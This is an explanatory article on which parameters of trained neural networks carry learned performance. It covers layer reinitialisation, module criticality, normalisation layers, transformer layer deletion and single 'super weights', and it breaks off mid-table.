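# Which parameters carry learned performance in trained neural networks: reinitialisation and ablation studies

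## Weights, normalisation layers and the ways of resetting them

Reinitialisation and ablation studies test which parameters a trained neural network's learned performance depends on. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps until the function does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Researchers then reset some of the parameters to their starting values, set them to zero, or replace them with values from another network, and measure how much of the ability remains. "Depends on" has at least four meanings in these studies, and performance may depend on a group of parameters in one sense but not in another.

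### Parameters, layers and checkpoints

Most parameters are weights. In the plainest kind of layer, a list of numbers x comes in, and the layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b (the biases) and applies a simple fixed function f to each result:

y = f(Wx + b)

A common choice of f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The numbers passed from layer to layer are called activations. They change with each input, whereas the parameters are fixed after training. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide the same small block of weights over every position in the image. Each block produces one feature, or channel, which is a map of where the block's pattern occurs.

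Before training, the software fills the weights with random numbers. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) describes these numbers as drawn from a distribution that depends on the layer's type and size. Training then runs for several epochs (passes over the training data), and after each one the researcher can save a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Checkpoint 0 holds the initial random values, and the last checkpoint holds the finished model. If checkpoint 0 is lost and can't be regenerated, the researcher can still give a layer new random values but can't restore its original ones.

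Many modern networks also have residual connections. A block with a residual connection adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

y = x + F(x)

A residual block adds its input x to F(x), the output of its layers, so x still gets through if F produces only zeros. ResNets, the image networks used in many of these experiments, are stacks of these blocks.

So are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, picture that vector as a residual stream running through the whole network, to which each block adds something. Every layer has an attention block and then a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP:

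x_mid = x + Attention(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads, each of which uses weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is added to the first. The MLP block processes each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a hidden layer, a non-linear function transforms every number there, and another matrix maps the result back. The attention and MLP matrices hold most of a transformer's parameters.

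### What a normalisation layer computes and what it learns

A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size and then applies a few learned numbers. Only these numbers are parameters, so the two steps need to be considered separately.

The oldest of the three common versions is BatchNorm, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, designed to speed up training. It takes one feature at a time and looks at the values of that feature across a mini-batch, the handful of training examples that the network processes together. From these values it computes a mean μ and a variance σ², and for each value x it outputs

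y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer computes μ and σ² from the data, and it learns a scale parameter γ and a shift parameter β for each feature during training.

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, kept the formula but changed where μ and σ² come from. LayerNorm computes them over all the features of a single example (in a transformer, over the vector of a single token), so other examples play no part. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, then dropped the subtraction of the mean. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the vector and multiplies by γ; as current language models use it, it has no β:

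y = γ · x / √(mean of x² + ε)

RMSNorm and LayerNorm normalise a vector in the same way when its mean is already zero. Most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), while image models more often keep LayerNorm or another method that subtracts the mean.

Ignoring ε, the vector (7, −1, 7, −1) has mean 3 and variance 16, so LayerNorm subtracts 3 and divides by 4 to get (1, −1, 1, −1). RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, √((49 + 1 + 49 + 1)/4) = 5, to get (1.4, −0.2, 1.4, −0.2). With learned values γ = (2, 1, 0.5, 0) and, for LayerNorm only, β = (0, 0, 0, 3), LayerNorm's output becomes (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and RMSNorm's becomes (2.8, −0.2, 0.7, 0). The first feature has doubled, and the fourth no longer depends on the input because its γ is zero. Under LayerNorm, the fourth feature always equals its β.

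If the same four numbers are instead one feature's values in four images, BatchNorm also normalises them to 1, −1, 1, −1, but it applies the same γ and β to all four.

Multiplying the original vector by ten would not change any of these results. A normalisation layer therefore cancels the overall size of a weight matrix that feeds directly into it, but not the size of one that comes after it, as Ba and colleagues point out.

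After training, BatchNorm uses a stored mean and variance estimated from the training data, so that the output for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch. These statistics are neither random starting values nor products of gradient descent, and they fit the trained layers. Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 3 and a stored standard deviation of 4, and resetting an earlier layer moves the feature's values to around 50. BatchNorm will then pass on values near 12, whereas later layers were trained on values near 0. Part of the damage would come from the outdated statistics, so anyone resetting layers in such a network has to decide whether to recompute them.

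Scale parameters usually start at exactly 1, so the scaling step does nothing at first. However, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, draw each scale parameter γ at random between 0 and 1 and start each shift parameter β at 0. These parameters are a small share of the total. In ResNet-110, an image network with 1.7 million parameters, γ and β together number about 8,300, or 0.48%. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, count 80,640 scale parameters in a language model with 1,028,065,024 parameters, or about 0.008%.

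The position of normalisation layers also matters. Early transformers normalised the output of each block. Models now usually use pre-norm, x + F(Norm(x)), in which the block receives a normalised copy of the residual stream and the stream itself is left unnormalised. There are exceptions. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists Gemma 2 9B as normalising both the input and the output of every block, and OLMo 2 as normalising only the output. Some models also normalise the queries and keys inside attention, which, as *SwiftQK* (2026) explains, keeps the attention scores stable in larger models. In pre-norm, γ comes right before a weight matrix, so one could multiply it into that matrix without changing the function.

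### The interventions

| Intervention | What replaces the trained value | Does retraining follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialise | The exact value the same parameter had at checkpoint 0 | Not in the basic test; reset-and-recovery experiments add it |
| Re-randomise | A fresh random draw from the starting distribution | Not in the basic test; some experiments add it |
| Zero | 0 | Usually not |
| Delete a layer | Nothing; the signal skips the layer | Not if the deletion comes after training; some researchers instead train the shortened network from the start |
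| Graft | The value of the matching parameter in another trained network, the donor | Varies from study to study |
| Freeze | Nothing; the parameter keeps its current value, often its random starting value | The other parameters train while it stays fixed |

The definitions of re-initialising and re-randomising come from Zhang and colleagues. They apply each operation to one layer at a time, leave every other layer at its trained values and measure performance immediately. If re-initialising a layer causes a negligible loss of performance, they call the layer "ambient" in 2019 and "robust" in the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022). They call any other layer "critical", but set no numerical threshold between the two categories.

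Re-initialising a layer restores the random values it had before training, while re-randomising draws new values from the same distribution. The rest of the network trained alongside the original values and may have adjusted to them, but it has had no chance to adjust to the new ones. Zeroing part of a network removes that part's contribution, whereas randomising it sends on a signal that has little to do with the task. In a residual block, zeroing everything the block adds to its input is the same as deleting the block, because the input still passes through. Without a residual connection, zeroing a layer stops the input signal from reaching later layers.

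If every scale parameter γ started at 1, re-initialising and re-randomising γ are the same operation, and both undo the learned rescaling. Setting γ to zero is far more drastic because it switches features off. In a pre-norm block with no shift parameters or biases, setting all of γ to zero means the block adds nothing to the residual stream. A result from "removing" γ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researcher set it to 1 or 0.

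"Ablation" is ambiguous in another way. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) uses it for setting parameters of a finished model to zero and evaluating the result. Wang and colleagues use it for training a model without scale parameters from the start, which tests what training requires. A finished model may have come to rely on a part that a network trained without it would not need.

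Graft experiments differ in what receives the weights. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) copy parts of a donor into an otherwise random network, then train the result. In the reverse experiment, which they call re-drawing, they put random values into those same parts of the donor, keep the rest, and train again. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026), the graft replaces whole layers of one trained model with the corresponding layers of another, without further training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses "graft" to mean copying a part's output on a given prompt. It uses "transplant" for copying the part's weights, so that the part computes a new output from whatever reaches it.

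### Four meanings of "carrying" performance

If a network's parameters are split into a group S and the rest, R, the claim that S carries the performance could mean any of the following.

It could mean that S is needed, so that resetting or zeroing S while leaving R trained makes the network fail. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) defines a necessary component this way, but cautions that the test does not show what information the component carries or why the model needs it.

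The claim that a subset S of the parameters carries the learned performance could mean that the network keeps its performance when S retains its trained values and the remaining parameters, R, are reset. It could also mean that the network can learn the task by training only S, with R frozen at its random initial values. The values S reaches this way need not resemble those it reaches in ordinary training.

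Finally, saying that S carries an ability could mean that the ability comes back slowly or never when S is reset and the network is retrained. This meaning needs a stated training budget and a comparison, such as resetting another group of parameters of the same size. The choice of which parameters can change during retraining also matters, because the ability could come back in R.

If S is enough, then some values of S work with a random R, so training S alone could succeed in principle, though gradient descent is not guaranteed to find those values. There are no other logical links between these meanings, as three invented networks with two parameters each can show.

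The first network outputs p·q·x and is trained to output 6x. Training takes p from 1 to 3 and q from 0.5 to 2. Resetting only p changes the output to 2x, so p is needed. Resetting only q changes it to 1.5x, so p is not enough. Yet p is trainable alone, because with q frozen at 0.5, training can take p to 12, far from the value of 3 it reaches in the ordinary run. It is also easy to recover, because the error after a reset immediately pushes p back up.

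Suppose instead that the output is the larger of r and s, multiplied by x, and the task is the same. Both parameters start at 1. During training, the researcher switches one or the other off at random, so each must be able to produce the right output alone, and both end at 6. Resetting either one alone leaves the output unchanged, because the other is still 6. r is therefore sufficient for the task but not necessary, and resetting it leaves no lost ability to recover.

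The last network outputs ReLU(u·x + v) and should give 0 for the input 1 and 2 for the input 2. Starting from u = 0.5 and v = 0, gradient descent reaches u = 2 and v = −2, which solves the task exactly. Resetting u to 0.5 makes u·x + v negative for both inputs, so the output and the gradient are both 0, and retraining changes neither parameter. The learned value of u is therefore necessary, and retraining cannot recover it. It is not sufficient, because resetting v to 0 while keeping u = 2 gives outputs of 2 and 4. No value of u solves the task while v stays frozen at 0.

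| Parameter | Needed | Enough | Trainable alone | Hard to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p in p·q·x | yes | no | yes | no |
| r in max(r, s)·x | no | yes | yes | no |
| u in ReLU(u·x + v) | yes | no | no | yes |

p acts like an input to an AND gate and r like an input to an OR gate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains this distinction for experiments that overwrite activations instead of weights. Breaking one part at a time finds every part of an AND gate, while restoring one part at a time finds every part of an OR gate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes that redundancy can make a part sufficient but unnecessary. Resetting r or s alone does no damage, but resetting both drops the output from 6x to x.

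## Resetting or removing whole layers

Zhang and colleagues devised the layer reset to find out how much each layer of a trained network contributes to its predictions. Let D be the number of layers, T the number of training epochs, and θ_d^t the parameters of layer d at checkpoint t. Re-initialising layer d gives a network with the parameters

(θ_1^T, …, θ_{d−1}^T, θ_d^0, θ_{d+1}^T, …, θ_D^T)

Re-randomising instead replaces layer d's values with a new random draw. Zhang and colleagues measure the error rate on test images. They also insert values from later checkpoints to see how early in training a layer reaches values that work in the finished network. Other researchers have since rewound layers in this way to locate memorised training examples.

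### A small network on an easy task

The simplest network in the study classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. It has three fully connected layers of 256 units each and a final layer that scores the ten digits. Re-randomising any one of the four layers reduces accuracy to chance. Re-initialising the first layer, which returns it to its starting values, also greatly reduces accuracy, but re-initialising any one of the other three has almost no effect.

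The first layer was trained with these particular random values in the layer above it, so it could learn features that those values turn into the right answers. The word "robust" can therefore mislead, because the network still depends on the second layer's original random values even though it can do without the changes training made to them.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the width of the hidden layers, training five networks from different random starts at each setting. In a narrow network, every layer mattered. On MNIST, the average damage from re-initialising a layer above the first shrank as the layers got wider. It also shrank on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, but less clearly. CIFAR-10 has about as many training images as MNIST and is harder to classify, so this suggests that a harder task leaves fewer layers close to their useful starting values.

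Zhang and colleagues became interested in resetting layers because they wanted to understand why very large networks do well on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise the training set. Classical guarantees on test error get weaker as the number of parameters, m, grows. If a fraction ρ of the parameters can return to their starting values with little loss of performance, the formula could use (1 − ρ)m instead of m, which would strengthen the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues concede that such guarantees are usually too loose to be informative for deep networks, and that the improved one would apply to the reset network rather than the one people use.

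### Deeper image networks

VGG networks are stacks of convolutional layers with no residual connections. On CIFAR-10, their critical layers are near the input, as in the MNIST network, but VGG networks have more of them. The upper layers are robust.

In ResNets, critical layers occur throughout the network. The network is divided into stages, and from one stage to the next the image halves in size and the number of channels doubles. The input and output of a stage's first block therefore have different shapes, so the skip path has to transform the input before adding it to the output. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating each stage as a small network whose sensitive layers are nearest its input.

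Residual blocks that tolerate re-initialisation also tolerate re-randomisation, whereas the final classification layer tolerates a return to its initial random values but not new ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the skip connection, whose contribution may outweigh the block's own. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 become sensitive, especially in smaller ResNets such as ResNet-18.

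### Reset, frozen and removed blocks

A block might be robust because the network never needed it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran three experiments on all the residual blocks except the first in each stage. They re-initialised these blocks one at a time in the trained network, trained a new network with all of them frozen at random values, and trained another new network without them. The table gives error rates in per cent.

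| Dataset and network | Intact | All these blocks removed | All these blocks frozen | One block re-initialised (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.23 | 11.74 | 9.77 ± 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet101 | 8.53 | 9.23 | 9.21 | 8.87 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet152 | 8.54 | 9.23 | 9.17 | 8.74 ± 0.39 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 34.74 | 41.50 | 44.36 | 38.54 ± 5.36 |
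| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 32.78 | 41.50 | 36.03 | 33.84 ± 2.10 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 31.74 | 41.50 | 35.75 | 32.42 ± 1.55 |

The networks differ only in how many of these blocks they have, so removing the blocks leaves the same short network, with the same error, at all three depths. On CIFAR-10, its error is less than one percentage point higher than that of the full networks, so the extra blocks were mostly unnecessary.

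On ImageNet, by contrast, re-initialising one block of ResNet152 lowers performance by 0.7 points on average, while training without any of these blocks lowers it by almost ten. The blocks therefore matter a great deal as a group, but resetting them one at a time doesn't show this.

On ImageNet, ResNet152 has an error of 35.75% with frozen blocks and 41.50% with those blocks removed, although both versions train the same layers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the random transformations in the frozen blocks are needed to maintain accuracy on ImageNet. This holds only for the two deeper networks, since freezing the blocks in ResNet50 gave a worse result than removing them on both datasets. The results for frozen and removed blocks have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of this reversal is due to chance.

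### Resetting many robust layers together

Zhang and colleagues found that layers that are robust to being reset individually cannot always be reset together. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, every layer above the first is robust, but resetting all of them at once ruins the predictions. Resetting every second layer does much less harm. The deeper ResNets on CIFAR-10 behave in the same way, and about half of their layers can be reset together if these are chosen carefully, for example by taking alternate blocks. ResNet18 still performs fairly well when all its robust blocks are reset together. In deeper networks, each block therefore matters less, but resetting blocks together does more harm.

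There are at least two reasons to expect this. First, two layers may do overlapping work, so if either is reset, the other can still do it, as with the parameters r and s in max(r, s)·x. Second, errors can build up. A reset layer distorts the signal somewhat, and a trained layer after it may be able to compensate, but a run of reset layers distorts the signal further at each step. The success of resetting alternate layers fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

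The frozen networks perform far better than networks after a joint reset, even though both have the same number of random blocks in the same places. The remaining layers of the frozen networks learned with random blocks around them from the start. Much of the damage in a joint reset must therefore come from a mismatch between the reset layers and the trained ones, and not simply from the loss of what the reset layers had learned.

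Replacing the weights in a few scattered blocks with random values does little harm. In an experiment on defending networks against deliberately misleading images, Zhang and colleagues built a ResNet with four stages of four blocks. At test time, they gave random weights to one randomly chosen block in each stage. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell only from 90.1% to 88.2%.

*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports a similar contrast in a network where some layers contain several MLPs, called experts, and a small router that picks two of them for each piece of the image. Making a single router choose at random did little harm at most intermediate layers, with two exceptions, the worse of which was the second-to-last of these layers. But performance dropped quickly when the researchers randomised the routers cumulatively from the bottom up.

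### Distance moved and module criticality

In the MNIST network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between a layer's robustness and how far its weights had moved during training, measured either as the root-mean-square change per weight or as the largest change in any single weight. Gradients can grow as they pass backwards through a network, which would give the bottom layers larger updates and might explain why they are critical. Zhang and colleagues object that sensitivity would then fall off gradually from layer to layer, whereas in the MNIST network it drops sharply after the first.

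The distance a layer's weights move during training is a poor guide to how critical the layer is, but in larger networks it is sometimes informative, contrary to the usual summary that distance doesn't matter. In a 16-layer VGG, some weights in the robust upper layers moved a long way, but the root-mean-square change followed the robustness pattern. In ResNet50, the critical layers had moved slightly further than the others. Zhang and colleagues still say in the abstract of their 2022 version that robust layers in many cases hardly change during training.

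The size of a change in weights is a poor guide to its importance because the change matters only through its effect on the output. If a feature is always close to zero, the weight that multiplies it can change a lot with little effect, while a small change to another weight may alter the predicted class of many images. The effect also depends on what the other layers do with the result.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, looked for a better measure. They reset single convolutional layers of ResNet18, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reset whole blocks, and again found that most resets did little harm. This held when they changed the distribution of starting weights or the training algorithm. A critical layer and a robust one had similar singular values, the factors by which a weight matrix stretches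 its inputs in different directions. The largest singular value of the change in weights during training didn't distinguish critical layers from robust ones either.

Their own measure follows the straight line between a layer's initial and final weights. At a point α on that line, the layer has the weights

(1 − α)·θ_d^0 + α·θ_d^T

so α = 0 is a full reset and α = 1 is the trained layer. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to these weights, keep every other layer trained, and check whether the average training error stays below a chosen limit ε. Module criticality is the smallest value of

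α² · ‖θ_d^T − θ_d^0‖² / σ²

among all the pairs of α and σ, each between 0 and 1, that pass the check. The double bars stand for the ordinary distance between the two sets of weights. A layer has low criticality if one can slide it most of the way back to its starting point and shake it hard as well. Chatterji and colleagues picture this as rolling a ball along a valley in the loss, where a wide valley allows a large ball.

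Suppose two layers have both moved a squared distance of 100. The first passes the check at α = 0.2 with σ = 0.1, so its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. The second passes only at α = 0.9 with σ = 0.03, so its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0009 = 90,000. A layer that still passes after a full reset (α = 0) with a little noise added has a criticality of 0, however far it moved.

Chatterji and colleagues add up the criticality of all layers to score the whole network, and use this score to predict the gap between test and training error. For nine networks of different designs trained on CIFAR-10, the score ranked 28 of the 36 pairs correctly, a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.55. The best rival measure reached 0.42. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the score's correlation was again 0.55.

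The score then failed on a comparison that looks easier, between four versions of ResNet18 that differed only in width. On CIFAR-10 the wider networks generalised better but had worse scores, so every pair was ranked in the wrong order. All the other measures that Chatterji and colleagues tried failed in the same way. A likely reason for the score's failure is that its formula still contains the squared distance, which, summed over the layers, rose from 1,409 in the narrowest network to 5,365 in the widest.

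### BatchNorm and stale statistics

Most of these results come from networks without BatchNorm. Zhang and colleagues left both BatchNorm and weight decay (a penalty that keeps shrinking the weights) out of their main experiments because both tend to change weights or activations for reasons unrelated to the task. Chatterji and colleagues also trained their VGGs and ResNets without BatchNorm, but used it in their fully connected networks.

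Training without BatchNorm or weight decay makes the resets easier to interpret, but it also makes the networks less like those used in practice. Adding both lowers ResNet50's error from 8.4% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.8% to 25.0% on ImageNet.

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the resets on networks with BatchNorm, the layers still divided clearly into critical and robust ones. But for many layers of ResNet50, resetting to checkpoint 1, taken after one epoch of training, did more damage than resetting to checkpoint 0, the initialisation. They suggest that aggressive early updates produce large changes in parameters or statistics, which later training rebalances. Consistent with this, a few layers on CIFAR-10 were much further from their initial values after one epoch than at the end of training, though the evidence was less clear on ImageNet.

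Stale statistics could produce such a result on their own. There are three ways to handle the stored means and variances in a reset block:

- Keeping the final statistics means normalising the output of old weights with numbers that describe the trained ones.
- Restoring the statistics from the same checkpoint makes the block consistent with its own past, but the layers below it have changed since then. At checkpoint 0 the stored values are usually just the software's defaults, mean 0 and variance 1, and describe no data at all.
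- Recomputing them means passing training images through the reset network with all weights fixed, and storing the new averages.

The first two options can also leave outdated statistics in every BatchNorm layer above the reset. Recomputing the statistics shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from them. If accuracy recovers, the missing weights did not cause the failure. However, recomputing also lets the network adjust a little to the damage, which is not allowed in the basic reset test, so it is safest to report accuracy both with and without it.

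LayerNorm and RMSNorm store no such statistics, so resets in most transformers don't have this problem.

### Resets after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on a new task. Checkpoint 0 therefore already works on another task, and resetting a layer to it undoes only what fine-tuning changed. If the reset does no harm, the layer's old weights were good enough for the new task. This is a more useful conclusion than a reset to random numbers allows.

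Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, applied the method to networks trained first on ImageNet and then on a new task, such as diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. The resets gave much the same pattern as in ordinary training, except that the final layer became critical. The researchers had expected this because the final layer has to produce outputs for the new task.

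Neyshabur and colleagues also extended module criticality by following the path that training took, as well as the straight line, and by scaling the noise to the size of the weights. By this measure, layers become more critical towards the output, which they take as support for the view that lower layers hold general features and higher layers hold task-specific ones. In the VGG networks, layers became less critical towards the output, but those layers were reset to random values, which can't replace the general features in lower layers. The extended measure and the plain reset don't fully agree, since on the X-ray task the plain reset showed that the first convolutional layer was critical too.

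*What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) uses resets for a similar purpose. Networks that started from transferred weights underwent few critical changes during fine-tuning, and their weights stayed close to their starting values, especially where transfer had helped most. The study concludes that these networks reuse the features they started with.

### Deleting and swapping transformer layers

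A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the stream can still pass to the next layer if one is deleted. Veit and colleagues showed in 2016 that ResNets tolerate such deletions, while convolutional networks without skip connections don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats the test on a transformer language model. Deleting the first layer was disastrous, but deleting any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token.

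Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the altered models kept between 72% and 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers kept more. A drop to 72% is substantial, but it can be consistent with the small changes in perplexity, because a model's top prediction can switch between two nearly tied words while its overall uncertainty barely changes.

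Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters, which deletion can't test. If each layer needed exactly the input that the previous one produced in training, a swap should do great damage. It often doesn't, which suggests that neighbouring layers make small and partly independent additions to the residual stream.

Lad and colleagues hypothesise four stages of processing, based on these and other experiments on eight models. The model first combines raw tokens with their immediate context, then builds up features for the task, then begins to form predictions, and finally removes features that add noise to the prediction. The first stage would explain why models perform so badly without their first layer, since every later layer was trained on input that had already passed through it. The middle layers may tolerate deletion because they contribute little, or because later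 layers compensate for the missing layer, which researchers call self-repair.

### Random values in one transformer block

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, replaced the MLP in one block at a time with new random weights and kept all the other trained weights. They call this reinitialisation, but Zhang and colleagues would call it re-randomisation because the values are new. They tested an image transformer and GPT-2, an early language model, each with twelve layers. The first block was again by far the most sensitive, and the middle blocks were somewhat more sensitive than the late ones.

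They also re-randomised a single, arbitrarily chosen MLP in models for five further tasks, and then fine-tuned the damaged models.

| Task | Measure | Intact | After re-randomising one MLP | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | accuracy (%) | 87.50 | 68.75 | 87.50 |
| AG News topics | accuracy (%) | 90.50 | 76.64 | 90.73 |
| DBpedia categories | accuracy (%) | 93.75 | 87.50 | 94.47 |
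| EnWik8 text | loss | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.95 |
| Penn Treebank text | loss | 4.52 | 6.97 | 4.46 |

The damage was large on some of these tasks, although Tran and colleagues call it relatively modest. On IMDB, where the model classifies reviews as positive or negative and guessing scores 50%, it lost half of its advantage over guessing. On Penn Treebank, the loss rose by about 2.4, which multiplies perplexity by more than eleven. Fine-tuning repaired nearly all of the damage, so the learned values in that one MLP were replaceable, even on tasks where the model could not do without them before fine-tuning.

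Tran and colleagues say a random block often does limited harm because the skip connection carries the signal past it, and because standard starting weights are small and centred on zero, so the block adds little. If they are right, re-randomising a transformer block is close to deleting it, and re-randomisation and deletion experiments should give largely similar results, as they do for the first layer.

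*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) put random values into single layers of BERT, a twelve-layer model usually fine-tuned for each task, and then fine-tuned it. This made little difference on three language tasks, except that the first layer mattered for judging whether sentences are grammatical. The study suggests that the layers may hold redundant information, or that the trained layers on either side may constrain the random one so tightly that it learns quickly during fine-tuning.

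### Rebuilding a text from a single vector

All these results depend on the task used to test the network. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) use a task quite unlike ordinary prediction. They freeze a language model and search for a single input vector that makes it reproduce a given text word for word. They lengthen the text one token at a time until the search fails, and the score is the number of tokens reached. SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model with 24 layers, averages about 335 tokens.

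Such a vector interferes with the model's other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a short passage from four options, Llama-3.1-8B scores 61.9%. With the vector placed in front of the passage, it scores 40.8% in the cases where the search had fully succeeded. Tarasov and colleagues then blocked attention to the vector in one of the model's 32 layers at a time. This sharply damaged the reproduction of the text in the earliest layers, but made almost no difference to either task in the late layers, where the vector receives the most attention. Blocking the first several layers together brought the HellaSwag score back to normal but made the reproduction worse.

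Tarasov and colleagues also removed layers from the top of several models, then briefly fine-tuned the shortened models. They report that the number of tokens a model can reproduce rises steadily with the number of layers kept. Qwen3-8B fits this pattern, reproducing 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. SmolLM2-1.7B is an exception, reproducing 404 tokens with four layers and 455 with eight, but 335 with all its layers. However, only the shortened versions had the extra fine-tuning.

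The number of tokens also depends heavily on the search settings. In one set of trials on the intact SmolLM2-1.7B, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the average from about 370 to about 540 tokens. A shortened model could therefore reach fewer tokens because it needs different settings, rather than because it lacks layers the task requires.

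## Single weights whose removal breaks a model

Setting one particular weight to zero can stop a language model from producing coherent text, even though removing a whole middle layer often does little harm. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call such a weight a super weight in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set it to zero and measure the damage without retraining. Starting weights are small and centred on zero, so this should be close to reinitialising the weight.

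### Finding a super weight with one prompt

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues list are in the down-projection, the matrix that maps an MLP's hidden layer back to the residual stream. If X_ik is the value of hidden unit k for token i, and W_jk is the weight from that unit to output feature j, the output is

Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk

Thousands of terms normally contribute to this sum. If X_ik and W_jk are both far larger than usual, their product dominates and Y_ij ≈ X_ik · W_jk. Yu and colleagues therefore run one prompt through the model and record the largest value entering and leaving each down-projection. In a layer where both values spike, the positions of the input and output spikes give k and j, respectively. They set W_jk to zero and repeat the search until the spikes have largely gone.

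In Llama-7B, the search leads to row 3968, column 7003 of the down-projection in layer 2. Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have no more than three super weights, but Phi-3-mini has six. They describe super weights as early-layer weights, but their list for OLMo-7B includes one in layer 24 of 32. All four weights listed for that model write to the same feature of the residual stream.

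| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks (%) | Accuracy at predicting a passage's last word (%) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211.11 |
| 7,000 largest other weights zeroed | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 |
| Super weight zeroed, its activation restored | 50.09 | 12.79 | 720.57 |

Some of those 7,000 other weights are larger than the super weight, so its size alone does not explain its importance.

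### How the damage spreads

The output spike is a massive activation, which *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) describes as 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than typical activations in the same layer. Massive activations can stay nearly constant whatever the input, so they act like a bias term. In Llama-7B, skip connections carry the spike through the later layers at the same size and position. Zeroing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%.

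Normalisation layers let one spike change the scale of every other component. If a vector has 4,096 numbers that are all 1 except for a single 1,000, its root mean square is about 15.7, so RMSNorm shrinks each 1 to about 0.06. If the spike falls by 75%, to 250, each 1 becomes about 0.25, four times as large. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that the function of outliers is to rescale the other components in this way.

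Removing the super weight makes a model output too many common function words and punctuation marks. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

To find out how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation, Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight and then restored the activation in the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but that figure may be too high. On two of the seven tasks, the repaired model's scores match the intact model's to the second decimal, which is hard to believe for a model with a perplexity of 720. On the other five tasks, it recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy. On a logarithmic scale, which training loss also uses, restoring the activation reversed only about a tenth of the rise in perplexity. Part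 of the remaining damage may come from the super weight's effect on other tokens, since it acts on the same feature for all of them.

The super weight produces the spike only when the hidden unit it multiplies also has a large value, so damage that lowers this value should also remove the spike. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, where the RMSNorm before the MLP and the MLP itself produce them together. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, find that a single input channel to that MLP controls whether they appear. Learned scale parameters are not essential to the phenomenon, since the OLMo models have super weights although their LayerNorms have no adjustable parameters. In BERT, however, some of the known outliers are LayerNorm weights.

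A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. Llama-7B needs its super weight, but it can't be storing its knowledge of English there.

### Replications and weights chosen by size

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, first checked whether the spikes depend on the prompt. In OLMo-1B, nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 texts. They then zeroed the weights at Yu and colleagues' coordinates in five models and tested the models on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

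| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
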